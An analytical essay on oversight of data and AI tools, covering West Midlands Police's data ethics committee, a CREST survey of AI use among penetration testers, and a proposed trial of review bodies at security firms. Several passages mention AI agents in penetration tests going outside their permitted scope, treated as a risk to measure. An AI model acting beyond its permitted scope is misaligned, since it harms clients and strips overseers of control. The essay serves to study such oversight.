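West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. The force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set it up to advise on proposed data and AI tools. The committee can't veto a project, but it publishes papers and minutes, so outsiders can read its advice on individual tools. That makes it more open about its advice than the UK Ministry of Defence's panel was in its first years.

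In 2019 the committee had many unanswered questions about a tool for predicting which known offenders would go on to commit more serious crimes, including whether it might discriminate. The following year its papers disclosed a coding error in another system, which the Home Office had funded to predict serious violence. The developers had believed that the system was up to 75% accurate, but once they corrected the error the figure was below 20%. The developers, not the committee, had found the mistake, but the committee provided a regular occasion for telling outsiders and a public record that journalists could use.

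A better way to judge such a committee than counting approvals and rejections would be to record each recommendation, what the force did about it and whether the tool later worked as promised. A committee that rejects nothing may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or the force may have dropped its worst ideas because it knew the committee would see them. Comparing the force with a similar one that has no committee would also help. Some of the published research is by Marion Oswald, a law professor who has also chaired the committee. She knows the process far better than an outsider could, but someone without a stake in the committee should check the conclusions.

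### What "69% use AI" can and can't tell a client

CREST found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI, so a client has good reason to ask whether its own tester does. An accreditation for AI-enabled testing probably also has many potential applicants.

But a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its reports and a firm that lets an agent break into hospital servers would both answer yes. A hospital needs to know which actions the agent takes alone, how many of them a tester checks and how often the agent has gone outside its permitted scope. Firms could answer the first question fairly reliably in a survey. The last would be awkward to answer, and some firms wouldn't know the answer.

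The results of surveys like this also depend on who replies. Suppose 100 of 200 firms answer and 69 of those use AI. The true share could be anywhere from about 35%, if none of the other firms use AI, to about 85%, if all of them do. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but firms that are proud of their AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. CREST could reduce the uncertainty by asking every member about its use of AI at renewal and checking a sample of the answers against logs.

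### The missing study

The designs differ mainly in whether there is a comparison and whether the researchers observed real decisions.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 63 students, 105 professionals | With and without a code, at random | Stated choices |
| Blinder and Morgan, Princeton | 100 students in the economic game | The same people alone and in groups | Results of decisions in a game |
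| Lombardelli and colleagues | 170 students | Alone and in committees, with and without discussion | Results of decisions in a game |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 AI companies | No earlier scores | Published evidence |
| SaferAI | 12 AI companies | No earlier scores | Text of safety frameworks |
| CREST survey | Penetration-testing providers | None | Firms' own answers |

The experiments have good comparisons, but the decisions in them are artificial. The audits and the survey cover real companies but cannot show what a commitment changed. None of these studies followed an organisation as it published a statement, revised it on a review body's advice and then acted on the new version.

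A trial could test the effects of written priorities and review bodies by randomly dividing about 90 security firms into three groups of 30. The first group would carry on as before. The second would publish a statement of priorities, and the third would publish one and also set up a review body whose advice management had to answer in writing. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the review body added. Assessors would take the results from the firms' records instead of asking the firms. The main measure could be how many days the highest-priority clients wait for a serious flaw to be fixed. Assessors could also count how often AI agents act outside their permitted scope.

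If firms' average repair times typically vary by about 20 days, groups of 30 firms would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 days, but would be too small to detect a change in rare events such as serious breaches. The trial would need to run for at least a year, because a review body has little to do until conditions change.

More than 100 firms have signed CREST's charter, so there are enough candidates, though volunteers would probably be more careful than the average firm. An AI developer could run a similar trial among the security companies that receive its models on behalf of clients. It could require all of them to set up review bodies and choose at random which go first. The models would be a year old by the time the results came out, but that would matter less than in a test of the models themselves, because whether managers act on written advice probably depends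 more on the managers than on the model.
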